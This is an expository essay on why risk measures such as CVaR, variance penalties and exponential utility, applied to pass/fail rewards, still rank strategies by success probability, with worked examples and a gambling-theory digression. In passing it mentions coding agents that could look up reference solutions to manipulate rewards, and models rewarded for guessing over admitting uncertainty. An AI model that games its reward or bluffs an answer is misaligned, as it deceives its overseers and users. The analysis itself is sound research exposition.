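# Why risk measures applied to pass/fail rewards cannot curb gambling, and where risk aversion must go instead

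## Pass/fail rewards, long shots and measures of risk

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. A scoring rule turns the result of each attempt into a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of language models often use a pass/fail reward, also called a binary reward, which is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. Every failure scores the same, however bad it is, which has led to a worry that systems trained this way learn to gamble. Risk-averse reinforcement learning, an older branch of the field whose methods give bad outcomes more weight than an average does, seems like the natural remedy.

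### Policies and the chance of passing

A policy is the rule a system uses to pick its actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes on sequential decisions, defines it as a map from everything observed so far to a probability for each available action. A language model fits this definition because it assigns a probability to every text it might write in response to a prompt. So does a coding agent, which is a language model that can run commands and edit files. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent's history of commands and outputs as the input to the policy and the next command as the action.

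One policy can earn different rewards on different attempts because its own choices and the world's response both involve chance. Standard training aims to maximize the expected reward, which is the average over all the attempts the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. When rewards arrive at many steps, as in a video game, training averages their sum over time (the return), usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor. Most pass/fail tasks for language models give a single reward at the end, so they need no sum or discounting.

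Write p for the success probability, the chance that a given strategy earns the reward of 1. Then

E[R] = 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

and an agent that maximizes its expected reward is simply maximizing its chance of passing. The particular numbers 1 and 0 do not matter for this. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training with two-valued rewards, also allows −1 for a wrong answer. The average is then 2p − 1, which puts strategies in the same order as p does.

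Developers can estimate p by having a model attempt the same task repeatedly. Song and colleagues had language models attempt each of many thousands of programming issues between 3 and 12 times. The models solved most issues either consistently or not at all, and the researchers kept only the issues with mixed results for training.

### What the verdict leaves out

Pass/fail grading suits tasks that a program can check. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) lists the usual checkers: an exact comparison with the known answer, a tool that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, a second language model that replies yes or no, and test cases for code. Training on pass/fail rewards can work very well. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correct final answers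 and did not constrain its reasoning. Its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) attributes such results to reliable rewards that the model cannot directly manipulate. Keeping rewards safe from manipulation takes some work. Song and colleagues, for instance, disabled two version-control commands that an agent could have used to look up the reference solution.

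Most public tests of language models are also pass/fail. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) surveyed popular evaluations in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and found that the vast majority grade answers only as right or wrong.

Software repair shows most clearly what pass/fail grading discards. SWE-bench is a collection of real bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of one team's training runs, describes a setup that uses about 280 of its tasks. The agent works in a sealed sandbox, running commands and editing files, and the tests determine its reward only after it submits. According to Song and colleagues, some tests reproduce the bug, others check that nothing else has broken, and the reward is 1 only if every test passes. A patch that fixes the bug but fails one unrelated test therefore earns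 0, the same reward as a patch that breaks the whole codebase.

The verdict is the pass or fail result. The underlying outcome is what the attempt produced, such as the quality of the patch or the damage it did, and the pass mark is the level of that outcome at which the verdict turns from fail to pass. The verdict hides differences among passing attempts as well as among failing ones. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding-agent runs, classed 10.7% of the passing runs in its graded set as "Lucky Passes", which had faults such as blind retries or no check of the result. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models, and some models moved by as many as five places when ranked by quality instead of pass rate.

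### Careful, Shortcut and Bold

Suppose the quality of an attempt runs from 0 to 100, the pass mark is 60, and an agent can choose among three strategies.

| Strategy | Quality when it passes | Quality when it fails | Success probability | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 50 | 0.25 | 52.5 |
| Shortcut | 60 | 0 | 0.30 | 18 |
| Bold | 100 | 0 | 0.60 | 60 |

Under a pass/fail reward, only the probability of success matters. Given all three strategies, the agent picks Bold, which also has the highest average quality, although four in ten attempts end at 0.

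The problem arises when Bold is unavailable, because the reward then ranks Shortcut above Careful, 0.30 to 0.25. In 100 attempts, Shortcut passes five more times than Careful, but its 70 failures score 0, whereas Careful's 75 failures score 50, just short of the pass mark. Average quality is 18 with Shortcut and 52.5 with Careful. Shortcut is a long shot, a strategy that raises the chance of passing by accepting much worse results when it fails. An agent rewarded only for passing reasons correctly when it chooses Shortcut.

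Whether this counts as gambling depends on the definition. People often use the word for a bet on something unlikely to work. In that sense Careful is the bigger gamble of the two, since it fails three times in four, and a pass/fail reward discourages gambling because it always favours the option most likely to succeed. Some researchers want this. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) proposes making agents reliable by maximizing the probability that their total reward clears a threshold, as for a traveller who must arrive within a time budget. If the threshold is the pass mark, this is the same as maximizing a pass/fail reward. There is little reason to object to gambling in this sense when a problem is hard, because the agent has to accept low odds whatever it does.

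"Gambling" can also mean accepting needlessly bad failures, and the complaint about pass/fail rewards is about this kind of gambling. Shortcut's failures are needlessly bad because Careful is nearly as likely to pass and gives a far better result when it fails. For example, a coding agent might hand back a program that no longer runs when it could have handed back one with a single remaining fault.

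Answering questions has the same structure. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that rewarding correctness gives language models an incentive to guess when they are uncertain. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average, even when a confident wrong answer would harm the reader much more than no answer.

### Three ways to weigh bad outcomes

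A risk measure is a rule that turns a distribution of outcomes into one number, which Grand-Clément calls a "score". The plain average is a risk measure too. Risk-averse training replaces the average with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight, usually because a policy can do well on average and still be unreliable. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory control policy that achieves high average product quality but occasionally pushes the process into an unstable state, damaging equipment and wasting material.

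A made-up factory of this sort can show how the common measures work. Let the reward be the day's profit in thousands of dollars. A steady machine setting earns 4, 5 or 6, with probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. A fast setting earns 6 or 8 with probability 0.40 each, and nothing with probability 0.20, when the process breaks down. The steady setting averages 5.0 and the fast one 5.6, so an agent that maximizes expected reward chooses the fast setting.

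**CVaR.** Conditional value at risk at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

where q(u) is the reward at the u-th quantile, so that q(0.1) marks off the worst tenth of days. Its purpose is to prevent a good average from hiding a disastrous tail. Take α = 0.25. The steady setting's worst quarter of days all earn 4. For the fast setting, breakdowns fill 0.20 of the worst 0.25 and days that earn 6 fill the remaining 0.05, which gives (0.20 × 0 + 0.05 × 6) / 0.25 = 1.2. The steady setting wins, as it does for every α below about 0.72. At α = 1 the measure is the plain average again. Many texts on risk deal in losses and so average the largest values; for rewards, as Grand-Clément notes, the bad end is the bottom.

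**Variance penalty.** With weight λ, this is the average reward minus λ times its variance:

E[R] − λ Var[R]

The variance penalty is meant to prevent erratic results. The variances are 0.5 for the steady setting and 8.64 for the fast one, so at λ = 0.1 the scores are 4.95 and 4.74 and the steady setting wins again. It wins whenever λ is above about 0.074. Panda and colleagues distinguish this aim from that of CVaR, which depends only on the tail, whereas a variance penalty suppresses spread in general. The variance penalty therefore also discourages spread on the good side. At λ = 0.2, raising the fast setting's best days from 8 to 9 would lower its score slightly, from 3.87 to 3.84.

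**Exponential utility.** With strength β, the objective is

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)]

and its purpose is to prevent many good results from offsetting a few terrible ones. The exponential does this by making low rewards count for much more inside the average. At β = 1 a breakdown day contributes exp(0) = 1 to the expectation, before weighting by its probability, and a day that earns 6 contributes about 0.0025. The scores come out at 4.76 for the steady setting and 1.60 for the fast one.

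At β = 0.1 the fast setting still leads, 5.12 to 4.98, and the order flips near β = 0.13. Prashanth and Fu (2018) explain in their survey, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, that a small β changes little because the objective approaches the plain average as β goes to 0. For small β, it is close to the average with a variance penalty of weight β/2. A negative β makes the agent seek risk (*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, 2026).

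| Setting | Average | CVaR at 0.25 | Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | Exponential utility, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.95 | 4.76 |
| Fast | 5.6 | 1.2 | 4.74 | 1.60 |

Grand-Clément gives another description of CVaR and exponential utility that makes the source of their caution easier to see. Each equals an ordinary average taken under pessimistic probabilities. For CVaR at level 0.25, imagine an adversary who may multiply the chance of any outcome by up to four. The adversary raises the chance of a breakdown from 0.20 to 0.80 and leaves the remaining 0.20 on the days that earn 6, so the average is 1.2, as before. For exponential utility, the adversary may change the probabilities without a cap but incurs a penalty, which grows with the distance from the true probabilities and shrinks as β rises. Under either measure, the adversary lowers the average by moving probability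 from higher rewards to lower ones.

Risk-averse objectives can be harder to optimize than a plain average. Prashanth and Fu report that finding the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance is NP-hard (in effect, intractable for large problems), even when the agent knows exactly how its environment behaves. The extra difficulty may be worthwhile when the risk measure changes the decision, as it did in the factory, where the reward distinguished a slow day from a breakdown. But a pass/fail reward records both Careful's 50 and Shortcut's 0 as 0. If an agent trained on that reward maximized CVaR, a variance-penalized average or exponential utility instead of the plain average, would it switch from Shortcut to Careful?

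## Why risk measures on a pass/fail reward rank options by success probability

Almost no risk measure in common use ranks Careful above Shortcut. CVaR and exponential utility never do, whatever their settings. A variance penalty does so only when its weight is so heavy that it also ranks certain failure above both. This is because the success probability p fully determines the distribution of a reward with two possible values. Careful and Shortcut fail in very different ways, but their reward distributions differ only in p, which is 0.25 for Careful and 0.30 for Shortcut.

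### The theorem and its proof

The result requires the risk measure to be law invariant and monotone. A law-invariant measure gives the same score to any two strategies with the same reward distribution. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, define a monotone measure as one that scores a random reward at least as high as another whenever the first is at least as large in every case. They report that most standard measures satisfy both conditions, including the average, the worst case, quantiles, CVaR and the entropic risk measure, also called exponential utility.

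For a law-invariant measure, monotonicity means respecting first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution dominates another if, for every level t, it gives at least as high a chance of a reward above t. When the reward is 0 or 1, the only one of these chances that can differ is the chance of a 1, so the distribution with the higher p always dominates.

Suppose every strategy earns a reward R of 1 or 0, with success probability p, and let ρ be a law-invariant, monotone risk measure. Then ρ(R) = g(p) for a single nondecreasing function g, so any strategy with the highest success probability maximizes ρ. If g is strictly increasing, ρ ranks strategies exactly as p does.

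A pass/fail reward equals 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so p determines its whole distribution. A law-invariant risk measure depends only on that distribution, so its score is a function of p alone, which we can call g(p).

Take two success probabilities p < p′ and draw U uniformly between 0 and 1. Let X equal 1 if U ≤ p and 0 otherwise, and let X′ equal 1 if U ≤ p′ and 0 otherwise. Whenever X is 1, X′ is 1 too, so X′ ≥ X. Monotonicity then gives ρ(X′) ≥ ρ(X), which means g(p′) ≥ g(p). The result also applies to real strategies that succeed on different occasions from X and X′, because law invariance gives rewards with the same distribution the same score.

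The coupling through U addresses an objection to monotonicity in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024). Holland argues that the condition almost never applies to two-valued losses, because one such loss can lie below another only if the two are identical or both constant. This seems mistaken. If one classifier errs on every input where a second errs, and on some others, its loss is never lower and sometimes higher, and neither loss need be constant.

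The proof works for any pair of reward values, not only 1 and 0, as long as the pair is the same for every strategy. It also doesn't use the underlying outcome, so if Shortcut's failures had a quality of −1,000 instead of 0, its score under ρ would still be g(0.30).

### What each measure becomes

For each of the three measures in the previous section, g has a simple formula. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) derives the formulas and calls g the measure's "Bernoulli profile", after the standard name for a two-valued distribution.

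If failures make up at least a fraction α of attempts, the tail that CVaR averages contains nothing else and CVaR is 0. Otherwise failures fill 1 − p of the tail and passes fill the remaining α − (1 − p). Dividing by α gives

CVaR_α(R) = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α)

For exponential utility, exp(−βR) equals 1 after a failure and e^(−β) after a pass. Its expectation is therefore 1 − p + p e^(−β), and the objective is

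−(1/β) log(1 − p + p e^(−β))

As p rises, the expression inside the logarithm falls and the objective rises, for every positive β.

For the variance penalty, note that R² = R when R is 0 or 1, so the variance is p − p² = p(1 − p), and the objective is

p − λp(1 − p)

The table gives the scores of the three strategies at moderate settings.

| Objective | Careful (p = 0.25) | Shortcut (p = 0.30) | Bold (p = 0.60) |
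|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Exponential utility, β = 2 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.366 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.195 | 0.480 |

All four objectives give the same order. CVaR even widens the relative gap, since Shortcut's score is twice Careful's.

The pessimistic adversary from the previous section helps explain why. For CVaR at level 0.8, it may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1.25. It raises Careful's failure rate from 0.75 to 0.9375 and Shortcut's from 0.70 to 0.875, which leaves pass rates of 0.0625 and 0.125, the scores in the table. In the factory, it could shift probability from ordinary days to breakdowns, but here it can only shift probability from passes to failures. It can't make Shortcut's failures count for more than Careful's, because both get a reward of 0, the lowest possible.

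Other measures also depend only on p. Holland notes that the expected value of any fixed function f of a two-valued result is linear in the probability. For a pass/fail reward, it equals f(0) + p(f(1) − f(0)), so any utility function that values a pass above a failure ranks strategies by p, however sharply it curves. Economists have also used this fact. A quantile is cruder because it can only be 0 or 1. The reward's quantile at level α is 1 if the failure rate is below α and 0 if it is above. For α between 0.70 and 0.75, Shortcut's quantile is 1 and Careful's is 0. Below 0.70, both are 0.

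### Earlier versions of the result

Classification researchers found this first, since a classifier's answer is also either right or wrong. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) studies a training method that minimizes the error under the worst plausible shift in the data. It proves that, with right/wrong scoring, the worst-case error is a monotone function of the ordinary error, so minimizing one minimizes the other. The paper describes this as surprising because the method was meant to produce a different, more robust classifier.

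*Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) gives the corresponding result for CVaR. The CVaR of the error at level α is the smaller of 1 and the error rate divided by α, so a classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR. Holland then extended the result to a broad family of criteria under the name "criterion collapse". For coherent measures, which must satisfy monotonicity and several other conditions, *Coherent risk from finite models* (2026) adds the end points. If the measure is law-invariant, the risk of losing one unit with probability t never falls as t grows, and it goes from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1.

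Risk-averse criteria do sometimes help classifiers in practice, for example when one class is rare. Holland explains this apparent conflict with the theorem by noting that real models have limited capacity and that training does not find the true optimum. Classifiers also usually train on a smooth substitute for the right/wrong score, and the substitute takes many values. Holland trained image classifiers from scratch and chose each criterion's strength by accuracy on held-out images. On two of the datasets, the best strength was zero in all five trials, both for exponential utility and for a worst-case criterion. This is what the theorem would lead us to expect, but it is weak evidence because selecting by accuracy favours whatever maximizes accuracy.

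Latha and colleagues use the reduction to show that risk-averse planning is hard. They take a problem about the probability of an event, give a reward if the event occurs, and observe that the best strategy under the risk measure is the one that maximizes that probability. Risk-averse planning is therefore at least as hard as the original problem. When an agent sees only part of its situation, planning for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the problem's size), and when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can settle every case. So for pass/fail tasks, adding a risk measure of this kind does not make a good strategy easier to find.

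### Variance and standard-deviation penalties

The variance penalty is law-invariant but not monotone in general. In the factory example, improving the best days lowered the score. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) lists this lack of monotonicity among the known defects of the mean-variance criterion. On a pass/fail reward, whether the defect matters depends on the weight λ.

The slope of p − λp(1 − p) with respect to p is

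1 − λ + 2λp

The slope is smallest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − λ. For λ ≤ 1 the slope is never negative, so the objective rises with p and the theorem's conclusion holds. For λ > 1 the objective first falls, reaches its minimum at p = (λ − 1)/(2λ), and then rises. It returns to 0, the score of certain failure, at p = (λ − 1)/λ.

At λ = 2, the score is lowest at p = 0.25 and returns to 0 at p = 0.5, so an agent with this objective would rather fail for certain than accept a chance of passing between 0 and one half. Careful has p = 0.25 and therefore the lowest possible score, −0.125. Shortcut scores −0.12, so it still ranks higher.

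The order of those two does reverse at heavier weights. For two strategies with success probabilities p₁ < p₂, the difference between their scores factors into

(p₂ − p₁)(1 − λ(1 − p₁ − p₂))

so the penalty favours the less successful strategy when p₁ + p₂ < 1 and λ > 1/(1 − p₁ − p₂). For Careful and Shortcut the threshold is 1/0.45, or about 2.22. At λ = 3 Careful scores −0.3125 and Shortcut −0.33, and an agent that had to choose between them would finally choose Careful.

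This is the only case among the three measures in which risk aversion favors Careful, as one might hope, but it does so only because Careful fails more consistently. A strategy that also passed a quarter of the time but wrecked the codebase whenever it failed would score the same as Careful, and a strategy that always failed would rank above both.

With this penalty, the agent also chooses either the strategy most likely to pass or the one most likely to fail, never one in between. As a function of p, the objective is a parabola that opens upward, so its highest value over any set of strategies is at the lowest or highest available p. Holland finds the same all-or-nothing behaviour in a generalization of the variance.

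The safe limit on λ depends on the size of the reward. If a pass earns v instead of 1, the mean grows by a factor of v and the variance by v², so the condition becomes λv ≤ 1. With a reward of 10 for passing, any weight above 0.1 can favor an option that is less likely to pass. Rewards of −1 and 1 differ by 2, so the limit is 0.5. Panda and colleagues allow any positive weight in their objective. That seems reasonable for the many-valued returns they study, but the same weight could favor less reliable options on a pass/fail task.

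Exponential utility has no such limit, even though it is close to a variance penalty of weight β/2 when β is small. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) point out in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* that the full objective contains the higher moments of the reward as well as the mean and variance. Those higher-moment terms keep it monotone. At β = 4, the matching variance penalty has λ = 2 and gives Careful and Shortcut negative scores, which ranks them below certain failure. The exact exponential objective gives them 0.070 and 0.087, which ranks both above certain failure and in order of success probability.

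Penalizing the standard deviation instead of the variance makes the problem worse at low success rates. With weight c the objective is

p − c√(p(1 − p))

For small p the square root is much larger than p, so for every positive c the objective falls as p rises from 0. It stays below the score of certain failure until p = c²/(1 + c²), which is 0.2 at c = 0.5 and about 0.01 at c = 0.1. Even 0.01 can matter, because a model that has just begun to learn a hard task may well succeed less than once in a hundred attempts. Rescaling the reward does not help, because the mean and the standard deviation scale by the same factor.

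### Ties under CVaR

CVaR satisfies both conditions of the theorem, so a strategy with the highest p always maximizes it. But a strategy that maximizes CVaR may not have the highest p, because CVaR is 0 for every p ≤ 1 − α. At α = 0.25, the level used for the factory, CVaR is positive only if p exceeds 0.75, so Careful, Shortcut and Bold all score 0, the same as certain failure.

An agent that maximizes CVaR at this level may choose Careful, but it has no reason to prefer Careful to Bold, or Bold to a strategy that never passes. *Boosted CVaR Classification* shows that this ambiguity disappears if the best achievable error rate is below α, because the strategies that maximize CVaR are then exactly those that minimize the error rate. Risk levels in reinforcement learning are often between 0.01 and 0.05, so the agent must be able to pass more than 95% of the time. Agents are far from that on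 hard tasks, where gambling is the greatest concern.

### Speed changes and direction does not

Training adjusts a policy's parameters step by step, in the direction that raises the objective fastest, which mathematicians call the gradient and write ∇. Since the objective on a single task is g(p), the chain rule gives

∇g(p) = g′(p) ∇p

where g′(p) is the slope of g. The risk measure contributes one number, and the direction is that of ∇p, exactly as in ordinary training. Wherever the number is positive, the step still raises the chance of passing, and any policy at which p can rise no further stays a stopping point. Only the length of the step changes.

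*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the identity applies to current methods for training language models, including ones not designed with risk in mind. In the method it analyses, the model attempts a prompt G times. If k of the attempts are correct, the method splits one unit of reward equally among them, subtracts 1/G from every attempt, and skips groups that are all right or all wrong. The expected update is again the gradient of a function of p alone. Up to a constant factor, the multiplier works out to (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))/p.

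| Objective | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Exponential utility, β = 2 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 1.95 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Reward budgeting, G = 8 | 5.22 | 3.06 | 1.66 | 1.11 |

As the multipliers in the table show, risk aversion on a pass/fail reward slows learning where the model usually fails and speeds it up where the model usually passes, while reward budgeting does the reverse. Under the variance penalty with λ = 2, the multiplier is negative at p = 0.1, so a model that starts with a one-in-ten chance of passing would learn to fail every time.

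These changes in speed can matter because training uses noisy estimates and has a limited budget, so training on a slower objective may end at a worse policy. When one model learns many tasks at once, the multipliers also change how much each task counts, which can move the optimum of the combined objective. But none of the multipliers depends on what happened in a failed attempt, so Careful's near misses and Shortcut's wrecks have the same effect on the update.

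### Blindness to success

The zeros in the CVaR row are a known practical problem. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) analysed the standard way of training on CVaR, which runs a batch of attempts, keeps the worst fraction α and discards the rest. Each remaining attempt influences the policy in proportion to how far its return lies below the α-quantile. The method therefore never learns from its best attempts, which they called "blindness to success".

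They showed that the problem becomes a trap when many attempts share the same lowest return, a situation that they call a tail barrier. If the barrier is wider than α, every attempt in the worst fraction has a return equal to the quantile, so its distance from the quantile is zero. Every other attempt has already been dropped. The whole gradient vanishes and the policy stops changing. For a barrier of width β (here a fraction of attempts, not the strength of exponential utility), the probability of escaping within n training steps is at most

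n exp(−2N(β − α)²)

where N is the batch size. With a million steps, batches of 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the bound is below one in ten million.

A pass/fail reward automatically produces a tail barrier whose width is the failure rate, 1 − p. For Careful, the width is 0.75. With the same batches and α, Careful's chance of escape over a million steps is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a maze where an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. A short path runs through a zone where, in one episode out of five, a guard takes away an average of 32 points. The short path has the better average return, and a longer path has the better CVaR. The standard method took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes fell in the worst 5%, so it never learned to prefer that path. In most training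 steps, the worst episodes all had the same return, −32, because they had reached neither the guard nor the target.

The remedy has two parts. The first starts training at a risk level of 1, the plain average, and lowers it to α over the first 80% of training. The second samples harder conditions, such as a guard who appears more often, which requires some control over the environment. In the maze, the agent took the short path with gradual lowering alone and remained blind to success with harder sampling alone. It learned the long path when the two were combined.

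On a pass/fail reward, the gradual schedule would restore a learning signal, but only for passing more often. The gradient points along ∇p while the current risk level exceeds the failure rate, and is 0 once the level drops below it. A policy that had levelled off at Bold's success rate of 0.60 would stop receiving any signal when the risk level reached 0.4, and would have learned only what ordinary training could have taught it.

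Newer methods that make better use of the data have the same limit. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a term that averages the quantiles in the tail. The agent can then learn quantiles from every attempt instead of only the worst ones, and the method clearly improved on the standard one in tests where risk-averse behaviour was easy to verify. But the tail average equals CVaR, so on a pass/fail reward the objective is still max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α).

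Return capping, one of the earlier fixes that Luo and Delage also review, caps every return at the α-quantile of the best policy's returns and then maximizes the ordinary average, so it uses every attempt. With a pass/fail reward, the cap can only be 1, which leaves the reward unchanged, or 0, which makes every reward 0.

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related weakness in a 2011 formulation by Bäuerle and Ott. That formulation gives the agent a running tally of its reward so far but holds back all the reward relevant to CVaR until the end of the attempt, which makes learning slow. The 2026 paper spreads that reward over the steps at which the agent earns or loses reward. Its formula gives 0 at any step with a reward of 0, so it can't spread the reward when the only reward is a verdict at the end.

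These methods all solve a real problem for rewards with many values, where CVaR reflects how bad the tail is but that information is hard to extract. They don't solve the problem for a pass/fail reward, which doesn't record how bad a failure is.

### Rewards with a third value

The theorem assumes a single reward with two possible values and a risk measure applied once to its distribution. It does not cover measures applied stage by stage or across several tasks, or rewards changed to include a third value. Two common features of reinforcement learning add a third value even when nobody intends to address risk.

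Discounting is one exception. If a later pass is worth less than an earlier one, the reward depends on when the agent succeeds as well as whether it does, so Latha and colleagues have to treat discounted rewards separately. Suppose a pass loses 1% of its value with each step. One strategy passes 70% of the time, after 10 steps, when a pass is worth 0.90. Another passes 90% of the time, after 60 steps, when a pass is worth 0.55. The faster strategy has the higher average reward (0.63 to 0.49), but the slower, more reliable one has the higher CVaR at level 0.5 (0.44 to 0.36), so using CVaR changes the decision.

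CVaR still has a flat region when the reward is discounted, however. Latha and colleagues prove that a nonnegative reward has a positive CVaR at level α only if the chance of a positive reward exceeds 1 − α. A discounted pass/fail reward with p below 1 − α therefore has a CVaR of zero and gives no signal.

The other common feature is a small penalty for each step, as in the maze. Unlike discounting, which leaves a 0 at 0, this gives failures of different lengths different scores. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, a failure after 10 steps scores −0.1 and a failure after 50 steps scores −0.5, so a risk measure will respond to how long a failed attempt took. If Shortcut gives up quickly and leaves a program that no longer runs, while Careful works for 50 steps and leaves one fault, Careful has the worse tail, and CVaR will favour Shortcut more strongly than before.

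## The case for simply maximizing the chance of passing

Almost no risk measure can make an agent with a pass/fail reward prefer Careful to Shortcut. This is a defect only if preferring Shortcut is a mistake, and it isn't a mistake if the verdict records everything that anyone cares about.

Suppose a system writes formal proofs, and a program accepts or rejects them. A rejected proof leaves the problem unsolved, whether it has one bad step or twenty. Now suppose one approach has a 2% chance of working and another has a 1% chance. The worst case is rejection either way, so a cautious person and a reckless one have the same reason to choose the 2% approach.

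The low pass probability p only means that the task is hard. The spread of the results can also mislead, because it can grow as an agent improves. When an agent goes from passing 10% of the time to 50%, the variance of its reward rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

The same reasoning supports Shortcut when work below the pass mark of 60 is worthless, just as a slightly miscut key is as useless as a blank one. Careful's 50 is then worth no more than Shortcut's 0, so Shortcut gains five extra passes in every hundred attempts and loses nothing.

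### Bold play

A well-known example of someone who should care only about p is a gambler who needs a fixed sum of money and keeps betting until she either has it or is broke. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied this problem in a 1965 book. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must*, an exposition named after the book, works through the simplest version, in which every bet pays even money.

Say the gambler has 50 and needs 100. At American roulette a bet on red wins on 18 of the 38 pockets, so it succeeds with probability w = 18/38, or 47.4%. If she always stakes the same amount, measure her money in stakes, so that she starts with x of them and needs a. Her chance of reaching the target is

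(r^x − 1)/(r^a − 1), where r = (1 − w)/w = 10/9

With one-unit bets, x is 50 and a is 100, and the formula gives 1/(r^50 + 1), or about 0.5%. Larger stakes give a much higher chance of passing.

| Stake per spin | Chance of reaching 100 | Average number of spins | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 940 | 940 |
| 5 | 25.9% | 92 | 459 |
| 10 | 37.1% | 24 | 245 |
| 25 | 44.8% | 4 | 100 |
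| 50 | 47.4% | 1 | 50 |

The last column explains the pattern. On average the house keeps 1/19 of every unit staked. The gambler ends with either 100 or nothing, so her chance of success is her average final fortune divided by 100:

p = (50 − T/19)/100

where T is the average total that she stakes. One large bet exposes 50 units to the house's advantage once. One-unit bets expose the same money again and again until almost all of it has gone.

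Dubins and Savage called the best strategy bold play, which means staking everything on every spin, or just the amount still needed if that is less. A gambler with 75 stakes 25, and if she loses she stakes the remaining 50, which gives her a 72.3% chance of reaching 100. "Bold" refers to the size of the stakes, not to the risk of failing, which bold play makes as small as possible.

Siegrist proves that no strategy beats bold play by checking one deviation at a time. If no single different bet, followed by a return to bold play, raises the chance of success, then no strategy does. For example, a gambler with 50 who first stakes 25 and then plays boldly succeeds 46.1% of the time, compared with 47.4% under bold play from the start. The full proof shows that no such deviation helps, for any fortune and any permitted stake.

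A gambler who disliked variance would do very badly here. The standard deviation of her final fortune is about 50 under bold play and about 7 with one-unit bets, because one-unit bets almost always lead slowly to 0. If she penalized the variance of her final fortune with a weight above about 0.02, she would prefer the one-unit bets.

Bold play is best only because reaching 100 is all that counts. The gambler in this problem cannot leave with her original 50. If she could, and if 50 were worth more to her than 47.4% of what 100 is worth, she should not bet at all. She may also prefer a longer game, either because she enjoys playing or because, as Siegrist suggests, it might bring free drinks. One-unit bets give her about 940 spins instead of one.

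Maximizing p leads to large bets when the odds are poor but small ones when they are good. If the gambler had the house's side of the wheel and won 20 times in 38, one-unit bets would reach 100 about 99.5% of the time, and a single bet of 50 only 52.6% of the time. Siegrist proves that the smallest permitted stake is optimal when the odds favor the gambler. She can do well even without knowing the odds. *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability* (Berry, Heath and Sudderth, 1974) gives strategies that come close to the best possible chance whatever the odds on each bet.

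Limits on the stake also change the best strategy. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, proved that with poor odds, betting as much as the rules allow is not optimal when the maximum stake is an irrational fraction of the target. An earlier result, which Schweinsberg explains, shows why. Suppose the target is 100, the maximum stake is 30, and the gambler has 49. If she stakes 30 and loses, she has 19, and three wins in a row take her only to 38, 68 and 98. If she stakes 29 and loses, she has 20, and three wins take her to 40, 70 and 100. When wins are rare enough, needing three wins instead of four makes the smaller bet better. Exceptions like this affect how to maximize the chance of reaching the goal, but they are not a reason to maximize something else.

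### Paying people in chances at a prize

Economists use the same fact on purpose. Many theories of markets and auctions assume that people are risk neutral, meaning they choose by average payoff alone. Participants in experiments usually aren't risk neutral, even when the sums are small. If their choices contradict a theory, the experimenter can't tell whether the theory is wrong or the participants are cautious.

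The binary lottery procedure is meant to remove this ambiguity. Participants earn tickets instead of money, and each ticket adds, say, one percentage point to their chance of winning a single fixed prize. As with any two-valued reward, a participant who maximizes expected utility then ranks strategies by the chance of winning, whatever their attitude to money. Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008), in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*, point out that this holds for any size of prize and even if the participant's wealth changes during the experiment.

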